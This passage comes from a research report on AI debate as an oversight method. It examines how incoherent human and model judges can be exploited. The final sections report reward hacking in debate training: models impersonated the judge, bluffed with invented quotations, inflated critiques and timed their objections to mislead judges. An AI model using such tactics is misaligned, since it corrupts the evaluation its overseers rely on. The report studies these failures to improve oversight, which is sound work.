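The result is a single distribution that reproduces both tables. *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) proves the general case in the same way, by adding one group at a time. In a tree, each new group shares only one claim with the groups already added, so it can always be added. A judge who is coherent at every split is therefore coherent overall.

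This makes a tree much easier to check than an arbitrary set of claims. A binary tree with five levels of splits has 31 small groups, and someone could check each one separately. But one debate follows a single path through only five of them, so it would miss a conflict in any of the other 26.

If a claim recurs in different branches, even checking every group may miss the conflict. Let W be the claim "the test environment matches production". Suppose Y1 holds exactly when W and T1 ("the change passed its own tests") both hold, and Y2 holds exactly when W and T2 ("no other service failed in the test environment") both hold. A judge gives 0.70 to W and 0.95 to each of T1 and T2.

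| Claim | Judge's credence | Range allowed within its group |
|---|---|---|
| Y1, from W and T1 | 0.66 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Y2, from W and T2 | 0.66 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| X, from Y1 and Y2 | 0.44 | about 0.32 to 0.66 |

The judge's credences are coherent within each group of claims but not across all of them. The judge gives a probability of 0.30 to W being false, in which case Y1 and Y2 are both false. That leaves only 0.04 for W being true and Y1 false, and the same for Y2. The probability that X is false is therefore at most 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.38, so c(X) should be at least 0.62. The judge reached 0.44 by multiplying 0.66 by 0.66, which counts the doubt about the test environment twice. As a result, this judge accepts both subclaims and rejects X, while a globally coherent judge with the same credences in the subclaims would accept all three.

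*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) describes a simple test for acyclicity. Applied to groups of claims, the test repeatedly removes any claim that belongs to only one group and any group contained in another. If nothing remains, the arrangement is acyclic. In the example, the test removes X, T1 and T2 but leaves the pairs Y1–Y2, Y1–W and Y2–W, which form a loop.

Jha and Nechita (2024), in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, give an even smaller example. Three variables can each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the distribution for each pair says that its two members always differ. In the deployment debate, Alice's argument might end in three leaves in separate branches:

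- Exactly one of the billing and invoicing services uses the new field name.
- Exactly one of the invoicing and archive services uses it.
- Exactly one of the billing and archive services uses it.

The judge gives each service a 0.5 chance of using the new name and is certain of all three leaves. For billing and invoicing, this means a 0.5 chance that only billing uses it and a 0.5 chance that only invoicing does. The other two pairs work the same way, so the three distributions agree about each individual service. But each service either uses the new name or doesn't, so at least two of the three must match, and at most two of the leaves can be true. Coherent credences in the leaves can therefore add up to no more than 2, while this judge's add up to 3. A judge who gives each leaf 0.7 is also incoherent, because those credences add up to 2.1.

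If Alice's claim needs all three leaves, it must be false, because they cannot all be true. She still wins on every path, because the judge accepts whichever leaf Bob contests. To expose the conflict, Bob has to show the judge all three leaves together. The rules of Barnes and colleagues let him object to the structure of an argument, which would work if the leaves came from the same split. It is much harder if the leaves are on distant branches, because each split on the way down may be valid.

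Jha and Nechita study how often randomly chosen pairwise distributions are compatible with a single joint distribution. For three claims that each have a probability of 0.5, one third of the combinations are compatible. The possible combinations form a cube, and the compatible ones form a tetrahedron inside it with a third of its volume. A judge's credences aren't random draws, so this fraction doesn't estimate how often people are incoherent. It does show that consistency on every pair of claims can guarantee little about consistency across all of them.

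### How small gaps add up

The same separation of branches can hide many small conflicts. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to every claim in a binary tree with five levels of splits. The tree has 32 leaves, and each claim above them holds exactly when both of its parts do. If the judge regards the parts as independent, their credences imply 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 for the claim above them, so the judge is 0.0475 too high at every split. Someone who looked at a single split might dismiss this as rounding. The table shows the credence that the leaves imply for claims further up.

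| Levels above the leaves | Leaves beneath the claim | Judge's credence | Credence implied by the leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The judge's probability for the root is 0.76 too high. This is much more than five times 0.0475, because the root depends on all 31 splits, not just the five on one path. With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge accepts the root, although the judge's own views of the leaves imply that it is probably false. If those views are accurate, on average 1.6 of the 32 leaves are false. Picking branches at random will usually lead to a true leaf, so an honest Bob has to find a false one and persuade the judge that it is false.

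The Lipschitz condition measures this kind of growth. Suppose a program queries the oracle on all 32 leaves and outputs "yes" only if every answer is "yes". Lowering the probability of each "yes" answer from 1 to 0.95 then lowers the probability of that output by 0.81. K must therefore be more than 16, and the number of human rulings in the 2024 protocol grows with the square of K.

This judge is incoherent because it combines its credences with the belief that the parts are independent. The credences alone could be coherent. Suppose every leaf depends on whether the test environment matches production, and nothing else could go wrong. Then there may be a 0.95 chance that all 32 leaves are true and a 0.05 chance that all are false, so a credence of 0.95 in every claim is correct. Finding the conflict requires asking the judge how likely two subclaims are to be true together, as well as how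 likely each one is.

### When a term changes meaning

A judge can rule correctly on every leaf and still support a false conclusion if a word changes meaning partway through the argument. Buhl and colleagues raise this problem in their safety case sketch, a structured argument that an AI system trained by debate would be safe to use. They compare debate with an ideal but infeasible process that splits every claim in every possible way and asks judges about every leaf. Their argument works only if debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and the process is right about most questions. A proof about a debate protocol can support only the first of these conditions.

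One of their reasons to doubt the second is that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims. The argument would then look valid when it isn't, and judges who see only the leaves might miss the change. Examining every branch would not necessarily solve the problem, because the ideal process also consults judges only at the leaves.

In the deployment debate, Alice might support Y2, "it breaks no other service", with two subclaims:

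- If the change breaks a service, the overnight monitor raises an alert.
- The overnight monitor raised no alert.

Suppose the monitor detects only services that stop running. The billing service keeps running after the change, but it can no longer find the renamed field, so it sends invoices for $0. If Bob contests the statement about the monitor, Alice explains that "breaks" means "stops running", and the judge correctly accepts it. If he contests the absence of an alert, the judge checks the log and correctly accepts that too. But the company reads Y2 as a promise that other services still work properly, and in that sense it is false.

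This judge's credences may be coherent, because "no service stops running" and "no service goes wrong" are different statements, and the judge can reasonably believe one and doubt the other. The mistake is treating them as the same statement when moving from the leaves to Y2.

The danger is greater when the judge doesn't know the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a person who checks a step in advanced mathematics without understanding its terms. The person can see from the form of the premises that the conclusion follows. But this check works only if each term keeps the same meaning, and someone who doesn't understand the terms would find it hard to notice a change.

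According to Buhl and colleagues, *cross-examination* avoids this failure by allowing questions to separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. Bob could ask a fresh copy of Alice what "breaks" means in Y2, without telling it which subclaim is in dispute. If the copy answers "stops running", Y2 no longer implies that billing works. If it answers "goes wrong in any way", the subclaim about the monitor is false, and Bob can contest it. Prover-estimator debate, the safety case's example protocol, doesn't avoid the failure, though Buhl and colleagues hope that future protocols can combine the two. But cross-examination tests only whether Alice is consistent, so Judge Q could hear the same definition from every copy and still accept X while rejecting Y2.

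## How inconsistent human and model judges are

Judge Q thinks the deployment is safe but doubts that it leaves the other services working. Psychologists have studied this mistake since the 1970s. People often rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone, which is incoherent. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the *conjunction fallacy*.

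### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants say whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable, but 85% of 142 undergraduates chose it. Tversky and Kahneman then tried to eliminate the error by changing the wording, the stakes and the participants.

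| Task | Participants | Share who favoured the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, choice between the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Linda, ratings on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Linda, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Linda, choice of a statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
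| Linda, ratings on a scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |
| A patient's likely symptoms | 103 physicians | 91% on average |
| Borg loses the first set at Wimbledon, or loses it but wins the match | 93 people recruited through a newspaper | 72% |
| Choice between two sequences of die rolls, for a real $25 prize | 125 students | 65% |

In one example, the physicians read about a woman with a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Most of them ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than "partial paralysis". Of the 62 who answered a question about how they read the shorter description, 60 said that they allowed for other symptoms, so they hadn't taken it to mean paralysis alone.

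Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist, so adding feminism to the description improves the match. When they removed the details of her personality and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule. Adding a plausible motive has a similar effect. In one group, 23% thought a suspect was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. In another group, 50% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than to be a drug addict.

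In a debate, Alice can supply this kind of detail by telling a convincing story about a careful engineer and a well-planned release. Because of the conjunction fallacy, the judge may then believe X more firmly than one of its parts. This helps Alice if the judge rules on X, but if the debate continues, Bob can contest the part that the judge doubts, even if it is true.

Under a win-or-lose rule, Bob gains only if the judge's credences fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. In the rating version of the Linda problem, the combination averaged 5.6 and "bank teller" averaged 3.5, on a scale whose midpoint is 5. A judge who gave those ratings and used the midpoint as the cut-off would accept the whole and reject the part, as Q does. At a 1982 congress, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations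 the next year, and another estimated the probability of a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Their average estimates were 0.14% and 0.47%. The forecasters broke the conjunction rule, but Bob could not gain from their error because any ordinary cut-off would reject both statements.

A judge who rules on one leaf never sees the whole and the part together. Tversky and Kahneman also tested this, giving some people a list with both statements and others a list with only one. In either format, undergraduates gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller an average rank of 4.4 (1 being the most probable). Separate judges would therefore have revealed the conflict, and showing people both statements didn't remove it. Even among 32 doctoral students trained in decision theory, 85% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable when both statements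 were on the list.

An honest debater would naturally respond by explaining the conflict to the judge, and one experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers showed 58 undergraduates two short arguments about Linda. One pointed out that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other appealed to her resemblance to a feminist. The argument from resemblance is invalid, but 65% of the students preferred it. In the die problem, however, 76% of 88 students preferred the valid argument. Both groups compared two written arguments and heard no replies, so a longer exchange might work better. Physicians who discussed their own errors in a group didn't defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

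Some psychologists think that the wording causes part of the effect, because "probable" has several everyday meanings. People make the error much less often when asked for a number of cases instead of a probability. But most people still chose the worse bet in the die problem, which never mentioned probability. A misunderstanding about wording would also matter in a debate, because the judge's answer decides who wins even if the judge was asked for a probability and instead assessed how plausible the story was.

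### Listing the parts of an event

Listing the ways in which something could happen usually makes it seem more probable. People give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. This is the *unpacking effect*, and Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain it by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description H has some support s(H), which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of H against an alternative A is

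s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind, so unpacking H raises the probability a person gives H, and unpacking A lowers it. The formula also implies that a person's probabilities for H and A add up to 1 when they are the only two possibilities. When a person judges three or more possibilities one at a time, the total tends to exceed 1, because each possibility is described specifically when it is judged, while the others are lumped together.

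The effect occurs even when people have no reason to take the question as a hint, as they might if they assumed the experimenter mentioned heart disease for a reason. Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was random, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky extended the theory to distinguish listing the parts in a single question from asking about each part separately. The total can rise when the parts are listed, and again when they are judged separately. Later research has found unpacking effects in many other areas of judgement.

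The effect favours a debater who can list ways their side could be right. Bob might say that the change "could break billing, invoicing, the archive or some other service". Suppose this raises the judge's credence in a breakage from 0.40 to 0.55, and so lowers the credence in Y2 from 0.60 to 0.45. Bob now wins if the judge rules on Y2, although he has presented no evidence about any of the services. The list helps him less if the debate moves to billing alone, because the judge may give a billing breakage a credence of only 0.15.

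If the debate does move on, Alice benefits from splitting Y2 into subclaims such as "it doesn't break billing" and "it doesn't break invoicing". Going through the services may make the judge more worried about Y2 as a whole, but the judge can still accept each subclaim easily. The judge would then accept the parts and reject the whole, as Judge P does. The unpacking effect pushes judges toward P's pattern, and the conjunction fallacy pushes them toward Q's. In either case, the more detailed version may be more accurate. For example, a judge who had forgotten that the archive reads the same data is right to worry more after hearing the list.

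### Heuristics or noise

Psychologists disagree about the cause of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people rely on heuristics such as resemblance, which don't follow the rules of probability. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argued in *Surprisingly Rational* (2014) that people do follow those rules, but with random noise in their reasoning. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) that people are incoherent because they reason from a limited number of mental samples.

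The answer matters for debate because averaging many rulings removes random errors but leaves a stable bias that a debater can learn to predict. It might seem to follow that averaging would solve the problem if the noise account is right. A simple model shows why it may not. Suppose a judge imagines many situations, counts how often a statement is true in them, and misreads each situation with probability d. If the statement is true in a share p of the situations, the judge's average answer is

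(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = p + d(1 − 2p).

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.02 becomes 0.116 on average, and 0.90 becomes 0.82. Random misreadings pull every answer toward 0.5, so averaging more answers does not recover p.

This model reproduces much of what support theory predicts. The average answers for a statement and its negation add up to 1, because the two pulls cancel. But suppose the change will break at most one of ten services, each with probability 0.02. The judge's average answer is 0.116 for each service, so the ten answers add up to 1.16, while its average answer for "it breaks one of them" is only 0.26.

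The conjunction fallacy is harder for the model to produce. If the judge misreads every statement equally often, the average answer for a combination can't exceed the average for one of its parts. Independent random errors would then put the combination above its part in at most half of cases, compared with 85% in the Linda problem. To reach that rate, the model needs a higher error rate for more complicated statements. If "bank teller" has a probability of 0.05 and an error rate of 0.1, its average answer is 0.14. If "feminist bank teller" has a probability of 0.04 and an error rate of 0.2, its average answer is about 0.22. With these error rates, averaging more answers would make the fallacy appear more consistently.

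Under the noise model, a judge with a cut-off of 0.5 still has some protection. Misreading pulls answers toward 0.5 but, as long as d is below one half, never moves the average past it. The averaged judge therefore accepts exactly the statements whose underlying probability is above 0.5, and those probabilities are coherent. This means Bob can't overturn an accepted conjunction by attacking one of its parts, and neither P's credences nor Q's could arise as averages. The protection disappears at other cut-offs. At 0.9, for instance, the judge would reject a statement with a probability of 0.95, because the average answer is 0.86.

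The heuristics account offers no such protection, since a vivid description can lead a judge to put the probability of the whole above 0.5 and that of a part below it. The Linda ratings of 5.6 and 3.5 favour that account, provided the midpoint of the scale corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The close match between probability and resemblance also favours it. When one group ranked the statements by probability and another by how well they fitted Linda, the average ranks correlated at 0.98.

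Noise helps a dishonest debater even when it is as likely to push an answer up as down. Suppose the judge's answers average 0.90 for Y1 and 0.55 for Y2, and single answers typically vary by about 0.10 around these averages. Bob can't know which way the next answer will err, but he contests Y2 because he has about a 31% chance of winning there and almost none at Y1. If the designer averages 25 independent answers, Bob's chance at Y2 falls below 1%.

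### Language models and the rules of probability

Model judges may replace human ones in most debates, so their consistency matters as much. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models often broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied most if their average was near the middle of the scale. A judge would show this pattern if it estimated probabilities by imagining several situations and counting those in which the claim was true. With ten situations, the standard deviation of its answers would be about 0.16 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 for a probability of 0.1.

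Newer models rarely make the simplest errors. On 50 English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never gave a combination a higher probability than one of its parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Haiku's rate reached 15% in Chinese. All five models did much worse on a test in which a larger "dose" of some factor should move a probability in one direction, getting the direction wrong in 28% to 33% of English cases. That test relies on an assumption about how the world works, so a model can fail it without being strictly incoherent.

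A model can follow the conjunction rule and still contradict itself about a statement and its negation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this on 160 items, each with three possible labels. Of these, 100 were about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and 60 were about what conclusion a medical text supports. For each label, the researchers asked separately whether it applies and whether it doesn't, which made 480 pairs of questions.

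One study compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The study took Qwen's probabilities both from the chance the model gave to "yes" as its next word and from the number it wrote when asked for a probability.

| | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
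| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

If a debate used Qwen's next-word probabilities with a cut-off of 0.5, the judge would reject both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. A debater could win either side of these disputes by making the opponent defend whichever statement goes to the judge. When the same model writes its probability as a number, it more often accepts both statements, which gives the defender the advantage. A designer could therefore reverse which attack works by changing only how the probability is read.

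Jev is more consistent, but its contradictions occur mostly where they can change a verdict. The pair's total differed from 1 by 0.142 on average when Jev's credence in a label was between 0.3 and 0.7, but by only 0.018 when that credence was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Random variation between repeats of the same question explains little of this, since it would produce a gap of only about 0.013. Differences in wording might explain more, because the study used one wording for each kind of question.

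Like people, Jev gave the three labels probabilities that added up to more than 1 when it judged each label separately. The sum averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's next-word probabilities added up to only 0.71. Neither model showed the unpacking effect. Both gave a slightly lower probability to "the label is B or C" than to the equivalent "the label is not A". A debater who learned to persuade people by listing possibilities might need a different tactic for a model judge.

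### Stable inconsistency in claims with several parts

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested more complicated reasoning and separated stable inconsistency from noise. One item asks about a rumour that a textile plant will close. The model sees reports from several newspapers, along with records of how often some of them have been right. In separate conversations, it gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a particular newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if that newspaper is careful and if it isn't. The correct figures are 0.258 for "careful", and 0.114 and 0.374 for closure in the two cases. The direct answer should therefore be

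0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure implied by its other answers. Some items used a claim X made of several subclaims, all of which had to be true for X to be true. If Y is one of those subclaims, the rule becomes c(X) = c(Y) × c(X given Y). This test is stricter than the conjunction rule. A judge who gives 0.5 to Y and 0.9 to X given Y should give 0.45 to X, but the conjunction rule would allow anything up to 0.5.

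The results are in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale that gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points, and a gap of 0.8 separates 0.50 from 0.69. Potash asked some questions in three wordings. A gap that changes from one wording to the next is noise. The persistent gap is an estimate of the gap that would remain after averaging over wordings. The last column of the table covers claims with several subclaims whose evidence used words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

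| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average gap, verbal claims with subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.64 |
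| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.80 |

The two most consistent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Every model did worse on verbal claims with subclaims, which are closest to what a debate judge faces.

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap and similar noise, but averaging over rewordings would shrink GLM's gap more. If further rewordings behave like the first three, averaging over 25 would reduce the typical (root-mean-square) gap from about 0.54 to 0.15 for GLM and from about 0.57 to 0.30 for Gemini. The persistent gaps are estimated from only 57 items, so the intervals are wide and GLM's true figure could be close to Gemini's.

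On claims with subclaims, Haiku leaned on average in Judge Q's direction, giving the whole claim more probability than its other answers implied. Gemini leaned on average in Judge P's direction. These leans were small compared with the variation between items, so a debater couldn't rely on a simple rule such as "always contest a part". But if an inconsistency persists on a particular item, a debater can predict it by questioning the judge about that item beforehand. This is much easier with a model than with a person, if the debater has access to a copy of the model.

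Potash's results are also relevant to the hope that judges do better on smaller questions. On items with known answers, combining a model's answers to smaller questions gave a figure closer to the truth than its direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time. When the two figures differed greatly, the combined one was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Debating the parts of a claim instead of the whole might therefore help one judge and harm another. The comparison is imperfect because a recursive debate uses the judge's answer about one part instead of combining several.

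Longer reasoning didn't reliably make models more consistent. DeepSeek used about 16,900 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400. When rewording a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers didn't become more or less consistent.

### Scoring inconsistency by a trader's profit

Researchers have also measured inconsistency by calculating how much a trader could be sure to win by betting against the model. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, builds on earlier tests of logical consistency and introduces scores of this kind for models that make forecasts. These scores can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so they work for questions about the future or questions that nobody can check.

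Exactly one of the two tickets on a statement and its negation pays out, so the guaranteed profit is how far their total price is from 1. The average distances that Li, He and Li report are therefore also average guaranteed profits, at 0.064 per pair from Jev and 0.293 or 0.122 from Qwen. They also describe Jevify, an independent audit of Jev that used 4,749 groups of related questions and found a guaranteed loss of 0.081 for Jev and between 0.141 and 0.205 for ordinary open models.

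The size of the profit, like the rate of incoherence, doesn't reliably show how many verdicts a debater can change. Compared with Jev, Qwen less often wrote numbers for a statement and its negation that missed a total of 1 by more than 0.1. But Qwen's misses were larger, and it gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation in 57 pairs, against 32 for Jev.

### Preferences that go in circles

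Many systems have a model judge choose between two answers instead of giving probabilities. The judge may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such preferences are *intransitive*, and whoever decides which answers to compare first can influence which one wins. If the judge compares A with B and then the winner with C, C wins. If it compares B with C and then the winner with A, A wins.

GPT-4-Turbo showed intransitive preferences in all four settings in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The problem generally grew as the systems it compared became closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent throughout. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly reports fewer circular preferences for GPT-4o than for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Writing out its reasoning before choosing made a judge more accurate but also more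 intransitive.

Changing the prompt does not reliably fix the inconsistency. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier researchers tried six prompt templates and achieved only limited improvement. Giving each answer a single score and comparing the scores rules out circular preferences, because numbers have a fixed order. All of these judges are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. In recursive debate, circular preferences matter most when the judge compares the debaters' cases, and less when the judge accepts or rejects one leaf.

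### Judges during a debate

None of these studies measured a judge's coherence during a debate. Tversky and Kahneman's participants read short descriptions, and the language models answered isolated questions with no debaters trying to persuade them. Liu and colleagues' experiment with 369 human judges used debates but measured how far rulings shifted, not whether the judges' credences in linked claims were coherent. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a related experiment that would make small changes to the inputs of an oversight method that uses human judges and measure how much the outcome changes. The institute knew of no earlier work on this.

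Debate could make judges more or less consistent than they are in these tests. An opponent has a reason to point out some of the judge's inconsistencies, which may lead the judge to resolve them. But a debater also has a reason to tell the kind of story that led people to rate Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

An experimenter could test whether judges are coherent by asking for their credences in X, Y1 and Y2 after the final arguments. With a model, the experimenter can give the same transcript to three copies of the judge and ask each copy one question. People who answer all three questions may notice a conflict and correct it, so the experimenter would have to split them at random into three groups and ask each group one question. If everyone is coherent, the averages of large groups should be coherent too. But coherent averages wouldn't prove that each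 person is coherent, because the errors of judges like P and judges like Q could cancel out. An equal mix of the two would average 0.85 for Y1, 0.60 for Y2 and 0.50 for X, which is coherent.

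## What happens when debaters are optimised against a judge

An inconsistent judge harms a debate only if the debaters learn to use the inconsistency. They could learn to do so in training, which rewards whatever wins. Experiments since 2020 support the broad claim that debaters under pressure to win find faults in the judge. None of them tests the narrower claim that a debater can win by choosing to contest a subclaim where the judge's credences conflict.

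### Long arguments and tiny disagreements

In their 2020 experiments, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges. The online workers they first hired as judges performed poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention, so the researchers began screening judges with reasoning questions.

The length of the arguments was harder to fix. Two examples of honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement about any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. These figures describe only the two examples.

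The project's logarithmic scoring of probabilities helps explain such a high threshold. Suppose Alice gives a leaf 99.9% and Bob gives it 96%. If the judge's credence is q, Alice has the better expected score only if

q × ln(0.999 / 0.96) > (1 − q) × ln(0.04 / 0.001),

which requires q to be above 0.989. A judge who gives 0.98 to every leaf therefore sides with Bob wherever the debate ends, even if every leaf is true. This judge can be perfectly coherent, so Bob's wins don't depend on a conflict between credences.

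With a threshold this high, though, even a slight inconsistency could decide a debate. Jev's credences in a label and its negation should sum to 1, but near the ends of the scale the sum was off by 0.018 on average. An error of that size rarely matters with a cut-off of 0.5, but it is larger than the range from 0.989 to 1.

An unfinished honest argument about icebergs from the project shows why the choice of branch could matter. If the opponent had taken the debate to claim 9, the judge would probably have ruled against the honest debater, because the argument's author hadn't worked out which Wikipedia passages could support that claim. But a coherent judge might also doubt a claim without proper support, so we couldn't attribute the loss to inconsistency without knowing what the judge thought of the rest of the argument.

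### Training against a fixed judge

*Judge hacking* means raising the judge's score by exploiting its faults, without becoming more correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of the debate training.

Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote solutions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether the final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of eight separate rulings in Alice's favour. In the debate version, the same model played Bob, who wrote a critique and received the remaining share.

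| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, but the difference it made after accuracy peaked mattered more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

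Bob also learned to hack the judge. In early runs with no length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The team got its good results by limiting critiques to 50–150 words. Even then, Bob used bold type and capital letters and complained about ambiguities in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real. He learned the same behaviour when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, because attacking earned him more reward.

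Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that limiting Bob's hacking may also prevent him from explaining a real but subtle flaw. They don't object to Bob lying in itself. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, and they compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts.

Solutions can become more accurate even while a critic deceives the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that this happened in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate solutions to competition mathematics problems. The weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and call it wrong in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solutions kept improving.

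This is possible because Alice's reward only has to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, Alice still gains by being correct. A debater who exploits inconsistency could remove even that incentive, as Bob does when he contests Y2 before Judge Q in every debate.

An honest debater may also find it hard to learn to persuade the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob to classify Alice's solutions, he learned to do it accurately. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too hard to persuade or its rulings were too noisy.

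### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied *best-of-N* selection, a less compute-intensive form of optimisation. A model writes N answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge scores highest. This optimises the answers for the judge's score without changing the model.

The team used 28 questions that the debater model usually got wrong, covering programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. In the main experiments, the judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no", and the team used the probability the judge assigned to that word as the score.

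On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy (judge hacking). On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critique generally improved accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques helped no more than using ordinary ones, within the margin of error. The team notes that stronger optimisation might change this result, and that training might find tricks that work across many questions, which their method can't reveal.

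In one of the team's examples, the judge rejects a wrong solution because of a critique that also gives a wrong number. The task is to find how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposed formula gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. The judge scored the solution 0 after a strong critique that gave the answer as 4, and 0.59 after a weaker critique. The correct answer is 5, because the first step from the centre always reaches one neighbour, and reaching the other then takes 4 more steps on average. The judge was right to reject the formula but accepted a false reason, much as Judge Q may reject an unsafe change because of the wrong subclaim.

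### More rounds

If Bob's critique misleads the judge, a rebuttal from Alice might correct the error. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weaker version of their judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Bob began to bluff, sometimes inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Adding a rebuttal kept this judge reliable for longer, and Alice became almost as accurate as she did with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

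In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming questions and grid puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the proposer won more often.

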